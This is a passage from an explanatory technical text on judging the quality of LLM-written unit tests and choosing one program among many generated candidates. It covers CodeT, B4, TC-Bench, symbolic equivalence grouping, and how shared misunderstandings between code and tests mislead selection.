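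The models are now old, but the ceiling does not depend on their age. The more important limitation is that humans wrote the tests and the study assumed these tests never rejected correct code. Stroebl and colleagues left model-written tests as an open question and suspected that such tests could make the problem worse.

Iyengar later measured a different rate on HumanEval, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models, this share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This and the earlier result can both hold because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose 90% of the strong model's programs are correct and 10% of the weak model's. With the pass rates above, the formula gives about a 97% chance that a passing program from the strong model is correct, and 88% for one from the weak model. Because f differs between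 models, anyone who switches models has to measure it again.

### Scoring test writers against real submissions

These measurements need correct and wrong programs for the same problem, and programming contest sites hold thousands of them. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used such programs to build TestCase-Eval, described in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* It has 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 200 wrong submissions for each. It scores only test inputs, so it measures potential kills and leaves out the oracle problem.

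In one of its two tasks, a model reads a problem and writes up to 20 inputs. The best model tested, Qwen3-32B, exposed 95.7% of the wrong programs, close to the 97.2% that two experienced contestants averaged on a sample of 20 problems. In the other task, the model sees one wrong program and must write a single input that exposes it. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 43.8% of cases and the contestants in 93.3%. It exposed only 21.2% of the programs whose sole fault was being too slow. The second task requires finding the flaw in a particular program, whereas 20 varied inputs can catch most mistakes without anyone understanding them.

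Scores like 95.7% can be misleading because many wrong submissions share the same few mistakes, so a test writer that finds only those will still expose most of the wrong programs. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) deals with this by grouping programs that fail the same tests and counting each group once. Luo and colleagues go further in building TC-Bench, the set of 877 problems used in the earlier comparison of ways to get expected outputs.

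They start with a *passing matrix*, which has a row for each program and a column for each official test. In their version, 1 means that the program fails the test and 0 that it passes. An invented example for the repair task has four wrong programs:

| Wrong program | Ranks 4, 2, 3, 1 | One mechanic | Ranks 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: shares cars evenly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| W2: the same mistake, written differently | 1 | 0 | 1 |
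| W3: crashes if there is one mechanic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W4: makes both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

W2 has the same row as W1, and the row for W4 is the sum of the rows for W1 and W3. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. This matrix has rank 2, so Luo and colleagues would keep two wrong programs. The number of tests needed is also at most the matrix rank. Here, two of the official tests, the one with four mechanics and the one with a single mechanic, tell all the different rows apart and expose every wrong program.

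W1 and W3 are one possible choice, and W1 and W4 are another. To choose, Luo and colleagues compute the overlap between two programs: the number of tests both fail, divided by the number that at least one of them fails. This is 0 for W1 and W3, 1/3 for W3 and W4, and 2/3 for W1 and W4. W1 and W3 are the best pair because their failures overlap least.

Finding the best set for a large matrix would take too long, so the researchers use an approximate method called WrongSelect. It starts with a random set of the right size and swaps one program at a time as long as each swap lowers the average overlap. When no swap helps, it starts again from another random set, and it keeps the best set it found.

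Before this step, Luo and colleagues remove problems and programs that would make scores too high. They drop problems with a test that every wrong program fails, because a test writer could get full marks by finding that one test. They also drop programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, such as W4 in the example, and problems whose remaining matrix has a rank below 5. The resulting benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs, less than 2% of the submissions they started with.

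A suite's score is the share of wrong programs that its valid tests expose. A crash or timeout counts as a failure. On a sample of 100 problems, one method exposed nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only slightly more than half of those in TC-Bench.

The best result on the whole benchmark was 63.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4 with HardTests, which takes the expected outputs from a correct program. The best result without a correct program was the 36% for voting in the earlier table. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The selection also has a weakness, because a program whose row is a combination of other rows on the official tests could still behave differently on a new input. For example, W4 might contain a third mistake that none of the three tests reach.

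The official tests also let some wrong programs pass. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked 20,375 submissions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Five *coding agents* (models that can run commands and edit files) wrote tests after seeing only the problem and one correct program. Together they found that 906 of the submissions (4.4%) were wrong.

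To confirm each case, the researchers took the expected output from eight accepted programs, settled disputes with brute-force programs, and used a validator written from the problem description to reject inputs that broke the rules. They excluded 125 of one agent's cases after a larger group of programs showed that the original eight had been wrong. Nearly all of those cases came from a single problem. Across all the agents, they excluded 1,094 submissions because every input that seemed to expose them was invalid.

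Each agent's tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of the submissions that AtCoder had rejected, compared with 93.6% for the official tests under the same scoring. Xie and colleagues also tried the method on 41 Codeforces problems from 2026 without available official tests. Fifty of the agent's inputs exposed 95.2% of the wrong programs, more than any of the five other methods they tested. That figure can't be compared directly with the 63.0% on TC-Bench, which deliberately leaves out repeated and easy mistakes. These results suggest that a strong agent given a correct program can now write tests nearly as good as the official ones.

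Official tests also reject correct programs. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), OpenAI checked some of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the checked tasks had tests that rejected correct submissions. These tasks were more likely than others to have faulty tests, so the share for the whole benchmark may be much lower.

### Predicting quality without running the tests

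Running a test on a short function takes almost no time, but in a large project a tool may have to rebuild the software and rerun the tests for every changed version that goes into the mutation score. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the results from the text of the code alone. The model reads the source file, the existing tests and one new test, and predicts whether the tests will run without errors, whether the new one will increase line coverage, and whether it will raise the mutation score.

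The researchers labeled 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go by running them. They measured the predictions with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The best model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.69, up from 0.59 before training. On a separate set of projects, with tests written by newer models, its scores for the three predictions ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 depending on the language. A larger version processed all the examples in under three hours, while building and running them took several days.

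The predictions are more accurate on average than for individual languages. Bruches and colleagues call a test useful if it runs and increases coverage or the mutation score. For tests written by GPT-5, the model predicted that 33% would be useful, and 36% were. The overall prediction was close because the errors for Go and Java largely canceled out. The model predicted 41% for Go, where 67% were useful, and 27% for Java, where 7% were.

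More importantly, none of the three predictions is about whether a test matches the task description. A test counts as "correct" if it runs successfully on the existing code. If that code is `a * b`, the test "2 and 3 give 6" can count as correct, add coverage and raise the mutation score, even if the task was to add the numbers. Even perfect predictions would have this problem, so the method is best for discarding broken or redundant tests before running the rest.

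### Checking a suite in practice

Someone with a reference solution can check a suite in this order:

1. Write a validator from the task description alone, and drop every input that breaks the rules.
2. Run the reference solution on the remaining inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Where they differ, read the description again before correcting the test, since the reference solution could be wrong. If there are several correct programs, look closely at any input on which they disagree.
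3. Run the suite on wrong programs, such as old rejected submissions. If there are none, make small changes to the reference solution. Group the programs that fail the same tests, and count how many groups the suite exposes.
4. Read the wrong programs that still pass, and write inputs aimed at their mistakes. Try empty, missing, negative and very large inputs where the task allows them. Coverage can help here by pointing to lines that no test has run.
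5. Estimate f from wrong programs that played no part in step 4, preferably ones written by the model whose programs the suite will judge. Put it into the formula with a realistic p. If a pass is worth too little, add tests before generating more programs.

Without a reference solution, the expected outputs need more attention:

1. Write the validator and drop invalid inputs, as before.
2. Check the expected outputs against the examples in the task description and against any property that a right answer must have.
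3. Get each expected output in two ways, for instance from the model's prediction and from a brute-force program on small inputs. Work out the answer by hand where they differ.
4. Run the suite on several candidate programs. If every program fails a test, suspect the test. If some pass and others fail, check the expected output by hand, since that test will decide which programs survive.
5. Check a random sample of the remaining expected outputs by hand, including some on which the model and all the programs agree, because they may share a misreading of the task. If 30 outputs are all right, the true share of wrong ones is probably below 10%.
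6. Take some programs that passed and have a person judge them from the description. If 15 of 20 are correct, a pass is worth roughly 75% on tasks of that kind, and nobody has to know p or f.

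## Choosing one program from many

After a model writes several candidate programs and tests for a task, someone has to choose one program to submit. Without a reference solution, some tests will probably be wrong, and nobody knows which. The main evidence is the passing matrix, which records which programs pass which tests, and different ways of interpreting it can favor different programs.

### One matrix and three rules

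*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small matrix for the task of adding two numbers. Here it is with invented programs and tests filled in. Each column heading gives two inputs and an expected output.

| Program | 2, 3 → 5 | 2, 2 → 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | −2, 2 → −4 | 3, 4 → 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `a + b` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2: `b + a` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
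| 3: `a * b` | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4: `a - b` | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and so are the first three tests. The last two tests are toxic, because they reject the correct programs and accept at least one wrong program.

The simplest rule is to choose the program that passes the most tests. Program 3 passes four, programs 1 and 2 pass three each, and program 4 passes two, so this rule selects program 3, which multiplies. Program 3 fails only one of the correct tests and passes both toxic tests.

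CodeT, a method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, first groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Programs 1 and 2 form one group, and programs 3 and 4 each form their own. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The addition group scores 2 × 3 = 6, the multiplication group 1 × 4 = 4, and the subtraction group 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT submits program 1 or 2.

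Another rule doesn't use the expected outputs. It runs the programs on the test inputs, groups those that return the same outputs, and picks a program from the largest group. For the inputs 2 and 3, the four programs return 5, 5, 6 and −1, so this rule also picks program 1 or 2.

CodeT and the output rule are both forms of *agreement-based selection*, which chooses a program by how many programs, or programs and tests, agree on its behavior. They succeed here because two programs add and only one multiplies. If the model had also written `b * a`, multiplication would win under CodeT with a score of 2 × 4 = 8, and the output rule would end in a tie.

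### What CodeT assumes and how well it worked

CodeT adapts RANSAC, a 1981 method for fitting a line or curve to data that contains bad points. RANSAC guesses a fit from a few points and counts how many others agree with it. CodeT treats each matching pair of a program and a test as a guess about the right behavior, and the score of 6 for addition is the number of pairs that agree with that guess.

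This reasoning assumes that the model produces its programs and tests independently of each other, and that wrong programs are wrong in different ways, so two of them rarely behave alike by chance. Both assumptions can fail when the model misreads the task.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval task. They removed the examples from the task descriptions so that the model could not copy real tests. In these experiments they used the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing more tests more important than having more programs that behave the same way. In the small matrix, this gives addition a score of about 4.2 and leaves multiplication at 4, so addition wins only narrowly.

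The results below are for code-davinci-002. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems, and APPS contains problems from coding websites. The last column gives the share of tasks for which at least one generated program was correct.

| Benchmark | One program | CodeT | Any program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
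| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

On HumanEval, CodeT closed about 42% of the gap between submitting one program and always finding a correct one. On CodeContests it closed about 11%, even though the model wrote 1,000 programs per task.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing a group by only one of the two counts. These are the results on HumanEval:

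| Model | One program | Most tests passed | Most programs | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 29.9% | 41.2% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 44.4% | 50.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 65.8% |

For the two weaker models, picking the group of programs that passed the most tests was worse than submitting one program without any tests. For the strongest model, picking by tests passed was better than picking the largest group. Using both tests passed and group size was best for all three models.

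One task shows why CodeT counts the programs that agree as well as the tests they pass. The task was to write a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Sixty-one programs did this correctly, and each passed 218 tests. Another 30 wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, but each passed 226. Selecting by passed tests alone would have favored the wrong programs. CodeT chose the correct ones because there were about twice as many of them.

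Better tests helped even when the programs stayed the same. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for programs by CodeGen, a weaker model, CodeT's result on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. For programs by code-cushman-001, the result rose less, from 44.5% to 47.1%. Raising the limit from 20 to 500 tests per task improved code-davinci-002's result only from 62.2% to 65.8%.

### Where CodeT goes wrong

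With code-cushman-001, CodeT failed more often because it chose the wrong program than because the model hadn't written a correct one. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, the model wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked another group of programs first. On about 37 others, none of the model's hundred programs was correct.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined the 53 tasks by hand. They attributed about 20% to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, special cases that the tests missed, and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

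One ambiguous task was to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on "sum( first index value, last index value)". This was meant to be the sum of the first and last values. Three programs added only those two values, but four added every value from the first to the last, and CodeT ranked the group of four first.

A single trusted test can be more useful than many generated ones. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues added one example to each task description and discarded the programs that failed it. On CodeContests, submitting one program solved 1.0% of problems, CodeT solved 3.2%, and filtering with the example solved 9.9%. Applying CodeT after the filter solved slightly fewer, 9.6%, which the researchers attributed to the poor quality of the generated tests. On the introductory APPS problems, where the tests were presumably better, applying CodeT after the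 filter raised the result from 43.6% to 49.6%.

### Grouping programs by their outputs

AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, and MBR-exec, a method from the same year, both group programs by their outputs and choose from the largest group. The model supplies only the test inputs, so wrong expected outputs can't affect the choice.

Comparing outputs can also distinguish programs that pass and fail the same tests. Suppose the only test is that 3 and 4 should give 12. A program that adds them returns 7 and one that subtracts them returns −1, so both fail. CodeT would put the two programs in the same group, but the output rule would separate them.

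The drawback is that the output rule ignores the expected outputs even when they are right. It relies only on how many programs behave alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' version of the AlphaCode rule solved 55.1% of HumanEval tasks with code-davinci-002, compared with 65.8% for CodeT.

On hard problems, the largest group can be a poor choice. Chen, Hong and colleagues tried MBR-exec on the competition problems in APPS for which a model had written both correct and wrong programs. Picking a program at random solved 7.9% of these problems, while picking from the largest group solved only 3.1%. This may be partly because models sometimes answer hard problems with a program that returns its input or a constant, and such programs easily produce the same outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 4.5 such programs among the 50 for each APPS problem, although removing them barely changed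 CodeT's results.

### Treating the choice as a probability problem

Each of these rules makes hidden assumptions about how often programs and tests are wrong. Chen, Hong and colleagues make the assumptions explicit by describing each task with four unknown rates:

- p is the share of programs that are correct.
- u is the share of tests that are right.
- a is the chance that a wrong program passes a right test.
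- b is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

There is no need for a separate rate for correct programs, because they pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. This assumes that all correct programs behave alike, which does not hold for tasks with several correct answers.

Their method, B4, takes each group in turn and supposes that its programs are the correct ones. The tests they pass must then be the right tests, and the method can calculate how probable the whole matrix would be. If addition is right in the small matrix, then two of the four programs and three of the five tests are right. The wrong programs pass three of their six attempts at right tests and three of their four attempts at wrong tests. Together, these have the probability

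a³(1 − a)³ × b³(1 − b) × p²(1 − p)² × u³(1 − u)².

If multiplication is right instead, the probability is

a⁶(1 − a)⁶ × b²(1 − b) × p(1 − p)³ × u⁴(1 − u).

This calculation favors larger groups because they leave fewer results to be explained by chance. If addition is right, the ten results for programs 1 and 2 follow automatically and the other ten are attributed to chance, compared with fifteen if multiplication is right.

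The four rates are unknown, so B4 averages each expression over their possible values and gives more weight to the plausible ones. Ideally, the weights would match how often each value occurs, but that is also unknown. Chen, Hong and colleagues therefore take the weights from the Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution that makes the averages quick to compute. They prove that the resulting error is limited by how far the assumed weights are from the true ones.

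To choose the weights, they measured a and b for five models on HumanEval. Most values of b were close to 0, because a wrong program rarely makes exactly the mistake that a wrong test expects. The values of a were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. B4 therefore treats a small b as likely and every value of a as equally likely. It also favors high values of p and u, which rewards large groups much as CodeT does.

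With the settings in the worked example, addition scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², multiplication 1.15 × 10⁻¹³, and subtraction 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵, so addition is about ten times as probable as multiplication. But if the model had also written `b * a`, the same settings would make multiplication about 38 times as probable as addition. B4 analyzes the matrix more carefully than CodeT does, but it has no other information.

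The next table compares the methods on problems where the model wrote both correct and wrong programs. B4 has adjustable settings, and its column shows one of the three versions that Chen, Hong and colleagues report.

| Model and benchmark | Random | Most passes | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2% | 57.8% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
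| Codex, APPS introductory | 36.2% | 46.4% | 41.6% | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Codex, APPS competition | 7.9% | 16.8% | 3.1% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

Across all models and benchmarks, the three versions of B4 solved between 6.1% and 7.5% more problems than CodeT, in relative terms. On problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct, the gain was between 10.1% and 12.0%. The largest gain was on competition problems of this kind, where the share solved rose from 16.0% to 24.0%.

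Choosing the largest group of programs sometimes worked better than B4. For Deepseek-Coder on HumanEval, it gave a correct program 80.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the version of B4 in the table. A random pick was already correct 65.3% of the time, and counting programs can be enough when most of them are correct.

### When more tests help

Counting passes sometimes does worse than a random pick and sometimes much better. The rates u, a and b explain why. A correct program passes a test with probability u, the chance that the test is right. A wrong program passes with probability ua + (1 − u)b. The difference is the correct program's expected advantage per test:

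d = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b.

The term u(1 − a) is the chance that a test is right and the wrong program fails it, and (1 − u)b is the chance that a test is wrong and the wrong program passes it. As the number of tests grows, the correct program tends to score higher than the wrong one if d is positive, but the wrong choice becomes more likely if d is negative.

In the small matrix, u is 3/5. Program 3 passes two of the three right tests and both wrong ones, so a is 2/3 and b is 1. The correct program's advantage over it is 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2 per test, so over five tests the correct program passes three and program 3 passes four. For program 4, a is 1/3 and b is 1/2, so the correct program's advantage is +0.2 per test, and it finishes one pass ahead. The correct program has to beat every wrong one, so a positive average advantage over all the wrong programs is not enough.

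The advantage is positive when

u > b / (1 − a + b).

Chen, Hong and colleagues ran simulations in which a wrong program had a 40% chance of passing a correct test and a 10% chance of passing a wrong one, values they based on CodeGen's results on HumanEval. With these values, the share of correct tests only has to exceed about 14%, so most of the tests can be wrong as long as wrong programs seldom pass them. If the chance of a wrong program passing a wrong test rises to 50%, the share of correct tests has to exceed 45%. The number of wrong tests therefore matters less than whether they match the mistakes in the programs.

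A positive advantage also needs enough tests to show itself. With M tests, the expected lead grows in proportion to M, while the random variation grows only with its square root. A formula by Chen, Hong and colleagues gives the approximate chance that a particular wrong program passes at least as many tests as a correct one. In terms of d, it is

Φ(−d√M / s), where s² = ua(1 − a) + (1 − u)b(1 − b),

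and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the simulations u was 0.3, so d is 0.11 and s is about 0.37. The chance is then about 17% with 10 tests, 5% with 30, and 0.1% with 100.

Generating more programs makes choosing a wrong one more likely, because each additional wrong program could pass as many tests as the correct ones, or more. If the programs' results are independent, then with 30 tests and 8 wrong programs, the chance that at least one wrong program ties with or beats the correct ones is about 34%. With 80 wrong programs and the same number of tests, it is about 98%. Choosing a program by counting passes therefore requires more tests as the number of programs grows.

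By contrast, if the tests stay the same and the number of programs becomes very large, CodeT chooses the group with the highest product of its share of the programs and the number of tests it passes. In the small matrix, addition, the correct group, passes three tests and multiplication passes four, so addition wins in the long run only if multiplying programs are less than three-quarters as common as adding ones. Generating more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose addition if multiplying programs are below that threshold, and more likely to choose multiplication if they are above it.

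### Giving harder tasks more tests

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding tests when choosing the program that passes the most. They generated 200 programs and 100 tests for each task in HumanEval+. A test could contain several inputs, and a program had to get all of them right to pass.

More tests led to better choices for every combination of models tried. With GPT-4o writing the tests, the improvement was 11% for programs by Llama3-8B and 5% for programs by the stronger Llama3-70B.

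The measured error rates can be put into the formula for d, which is also the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong programs. On average, a test by Llama3.1-70B rejected 34.5% of correct programs and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. Taken at face value, these rates give a correct program an average advantage of about 0.54 per test. For tests by the smaller Llama3.1-8B, the advantage is about 0.40. Both are well above zero, so adding tests should usually help.

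The formula treats tests as independent, but a hundred tests that repeat the same mistake are little more useful than one. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. Its individual tests were less accurate than those by Llama3.1-70B, with a false-reject rate of 38.6% compared with 34.5%. But when they combined 100 tests, CodeRM-8B had the lower rate, 22.7% compared with 26.0%. They suggest that the smaller model's tests were more varied.

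Ma and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by the share of programs that were correct, leaving out problems with no correct program. Extra tests helped most on the hardest problems. This makes sense because most programs for an easy problem are correct, so even a poor rule will usually pick a correct one. A hard problem has many more wrong programs that could score highest by luck, and extra tests make that less likely.

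This suggests spending more of a fixed budget of tests on harder problems. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict p, the share of correct programs, from the internal state of the model that writes the programs. They then estimated the value of k units of budget as

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and assigned each unit to the problem where it would add the most. The gains were small, at most about half a percentage point on MBPP+, the version of MBPP with extra hidden tests. Even when the researchers used the true value of p, the improvement on HumanEval+ was modest.

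The choice of formula may be part of the reason. It gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it measures the value of writing more programs, not more tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they took it from work on a different problem and that it may not suit this one. The formula does not account for how accurate the tests are or whether the wrong programs pass them.

In the same study, counting passes also did better than CodeT. When Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests for programs by Llama3-8B, counting passes solved 72.0% of HumanEval+ tasks, compared with 65.3% for CodeT, 60.3% for MBR-exec and 53.6% for a random pick. This reverses the order in the older Codex experiments. One likely reason is that the tests were better, which increases d. But the methods used different tests, so the comparison doesn't show which rule would do better on the same matrix. Ma and colleagues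 counted passes on tests that could contain several inputs, while CodeT received single input-output pairs.

### Inputs that separate the leading programs

Many tests don't help choose a program because the leading programs give the same output on them. Every program in the small matrix passes the test with inputs 0 and 0. The inputs 2 and 3 are much more useful because addition returns 5, multiplication returns 6, and subtraction returns −1, so knowing the correct output is enough to choose among them.

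This reduces the number of outputs that someone has to get right, but it does not remove the oracle problem. A person could answer one question about 2 and 3 more easily than check five tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) mentions two methods that look for such differences. S* (2025) generates inputs that distinguish between programs, and DiffCodeGen (2026) compares programs' outputs and groups the programs by behavior.

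Separating tests also make a wrong expected output more costly. Suppose a correct and a wrong program return different outputs, and a model has to say which output is right. If it answers correctly, the wrong program fails, so a is 0. If it answers incorrectly, the wrong program passes, so b is 1. The advantage then becomes

d = u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1.

A separating test helps only if the model is right more than half the time. Ordinary tests can help at a much lower rate, because many wrong expected outputs match neither program. But if the model is right 70% of the time, d is 0.4, so a few separating tests can replace many ordinary ones.

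A tool can also search for separating inputs without a language model. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with unknowns in place of specific inputs and records the conditions that lead to each result. A program called a solver then looks for an allowed input on which two candidates behave differently. For `a + b` and `a * b`, it could find 2 and 3, but not 2 and 2, because both candidates then return 4.

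Their method works as follows:

1. Run every program on the examples in the task description, if there are any, and discard those that fail.
2. Compare each remaining program with one member of each existing group, starting with the largest group.
3. If the solver finds an input on which they differ, move on to the next group. If it finds none within the time limit, add the program to that group.
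4. If the program fits no existing group, start a new one.
5. Submit a program from the largest group.

Cho and colleagues describe a LiveCodeBench task whose inputs are lists of up to 13 integers between −9 and 9. All ten programs passed the examples in the description. The solver then found that for the list 0, 0, −1, one program returned 0 and another returned 1. After the remaining comparisons, the programs were in four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

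The method gives the solver any limits stated in the task, so that it doesn't separate two correct programs because of an input the task rules out. Finding no difference doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, because the solver searches for at most 15 seconds per condition and may miss a difference that is too hard to find in that time.

The researchers tried the method with ten programs per task from each of seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. These are the averages across the models:

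| Benchmark | One program | CodeT | Symbolic grouping | Any of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 79.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

Symbolic grouping closed more than half of the gap between submitting one program and always finding a correct one, without generated tests or further use of the model. Some of the improvement probably comes from the examples in the task descriptions, since a single example helped so much in the CodeContests experiment. The final step is still a vote among programs, so the method can choose a wrong program if many programs share the same mistake.

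### Where the remaining losses come from

A wrong choice can result from the programs, the tests or the selection rule. Galanti and colleagues measured how much each contributes when CodeT makes the choice. The small matrix can illustrate all three:

- **The pool of programs.** If the model had written only programs 3 and 4, no rule could have picked a correct one.
- **The tests.** If the only test had been "0 and 0 give 0", all four programs would have passed. No rule that looks only at test results could have done better than a random pick.
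- **The selection rule.** With all five tests, correct and wrong programs have different rows in the matrix, but counting passes still picks the wrong row.

To separate the effects of the tests and the rule, Galanti and colleagues calculated the result of a perfect selector, which always picks the best row of the matrix but can't distinguish programs with the same row. The rule accounts for the gap between CodeT and this selector, and the tests account for the remaining gap between the selector and the share of tasks with any correct program.

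The first experiment compared CodeT with the benchmarks' own visible tests, using separate hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. A compressed 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the generated tests and 50 programs per task.

| Benchmark | One program | CodeT | Visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
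| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

Generated tests were nearly as useful as the visible tests on MBPP+ but much less useful on BigCodeBench. To find out why, the researchers increased the number of programs to 500 per task. Depending on the benchmark, the selection rule accounted for a loss of 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points, and the tests for 5.4 to 18.6. A better rule would probably gain less than the first range suggests, because that loss is measured against a perfect selector that knows the right answers, which no real rule does.

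On BigCodeBench, the main problem was that many correct and wrong programs passed exactly the same generated tests, so separating them would take better tests rather than a better rule for choosing among them. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among 500, so neither better tests nor a better rule would have helped with those tasks.

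## When the tests and the code share a misunderstanding

A model that reads "sum" as "product" can write the program `a * b` and the test "3 and 4 give 12". The program passes the test, which looks like evidence that the program is right. This is a *shared misunderstanding*, an error about the task that appears in both the code and the tests. It does more damage than the same number of unrelated errors, and the selection rules described so far offer little protection against it.

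### How shared mistakes change the numbers

In the small matrix, adding a fifth program, `b * a`, makes CodeT submit a program that multiplies. Most of the tests are right, but the two wrong ones match the mistake in both multiplying programs.

A misreading shared by the code and the tests can make a correct program's advantage per test negative. The advantage is d = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b, where u is the share of tests that are right, and a wrong program passes a right test with probability a and a wrong test with probability b. Suppose 40% of the tests are right and a is 0.3. If the mistakes in the code and the tests are unrelated, b might be 0.1, and the advantage is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.22. If they come from the same misreading, b might be 0.8, and the advantage is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.20.

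The share of wrong tests is the same in both cases, but more tests have opposite effects. The table gives the approximate chance that a wrong program passes at least as many tests as a correct one:

| Number of tests | Unrelated mistakes (b = 0.1) | Shared mistakes (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

### Why separate authors make the same mistake

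If a programmer and a tester working separately each misread one task in ten, they will both misread the same task only one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. Engineers hoped for similar independence in *multiversion programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

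Defenders of multiversion programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the experiment had not followed the method's development rules closely enough. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only whether the failures were independent. Voting can still improve reliability when failures are not independent, but nobody can calculate the improvement by multiplying failure rates. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply the same warning to a model that writes both a program and its tests.

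Authors who never communicate can still make the same mistake because some tasks are hard for everyone. Suppose 10% of tasks have confusing wording, which any reader misreads 80% of the time, and readers misread the other tasks only 2% of the time. Each reader then misreads 9.8% of tasks. If we multiplied two readers' error rates, we would expect both to misread about 1% of tasks, but they both misread 6.4%, nearly all of them tasks with confusing wording.

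With language models, a shared mistake can come from three sources:

- **Context.** The test writer sees the faulty code, or the conversation that produced it, and copies its behavior. After reading `a * b`, a model may expect 6 for the inputs 2 and 3.
- **Model.** The same model misreads the same wording in two separate conversations because it has the same habits in both.
- **Specification.** The task description is wrong or ambiguous. If it says "product" when the user wants a sum, even a careful reader will write the wrong program and the wrong tests.

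### Tests written after faulty code

Context is the easiest of these sources to study, because researchers can show a model some code or withhold it. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests for 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The models saw the task description, a correct program, a faulty program, or the description with one of the programs. The faulty programs were wrong answers that models had given to the same tasks.

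These are the averages over the three benchmarks. The last column gives the share of the faulty programs that the right tests exposed.

| What the model saw | Tests that were right | Faulty programs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct program | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty program | 47% | 63% |
| Correct program | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty program | 47% | 42% |

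Adding a faulty program to the description lowered the share of correct tests from 72% to 47%, the same share as when the models saw only the faulty program. The description still helped expose the fault, because one correct test is enough to do that. But when tests are used to choose which program to submit, some of the incorrect ones will count in favor of the faulty program.

Huang and colleagues also found that tests written from the faulty program alone passed on it 34.8% of the time, while tests written from a correct program passed on the faulty one 26.3% of the time. Many of these passes may come from tests that are right but too easy, so the difference of 8.5 points is a better guide than the 34.8% figure to how often the models copied the fault.

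The models appeared to be misled less by their own faulty code than by faulty code from other people or models. The share of correct tests was 17.1 percentage points lower after faulty code than after correct code when the code came from elsewhere, and 8.5 points lower when it was the model's own. This is weak evidence because the results varied widely between models. Some had a higher share of correct tests after seeing their own faulty code than after their own correct code, in one case by more than 50 points.

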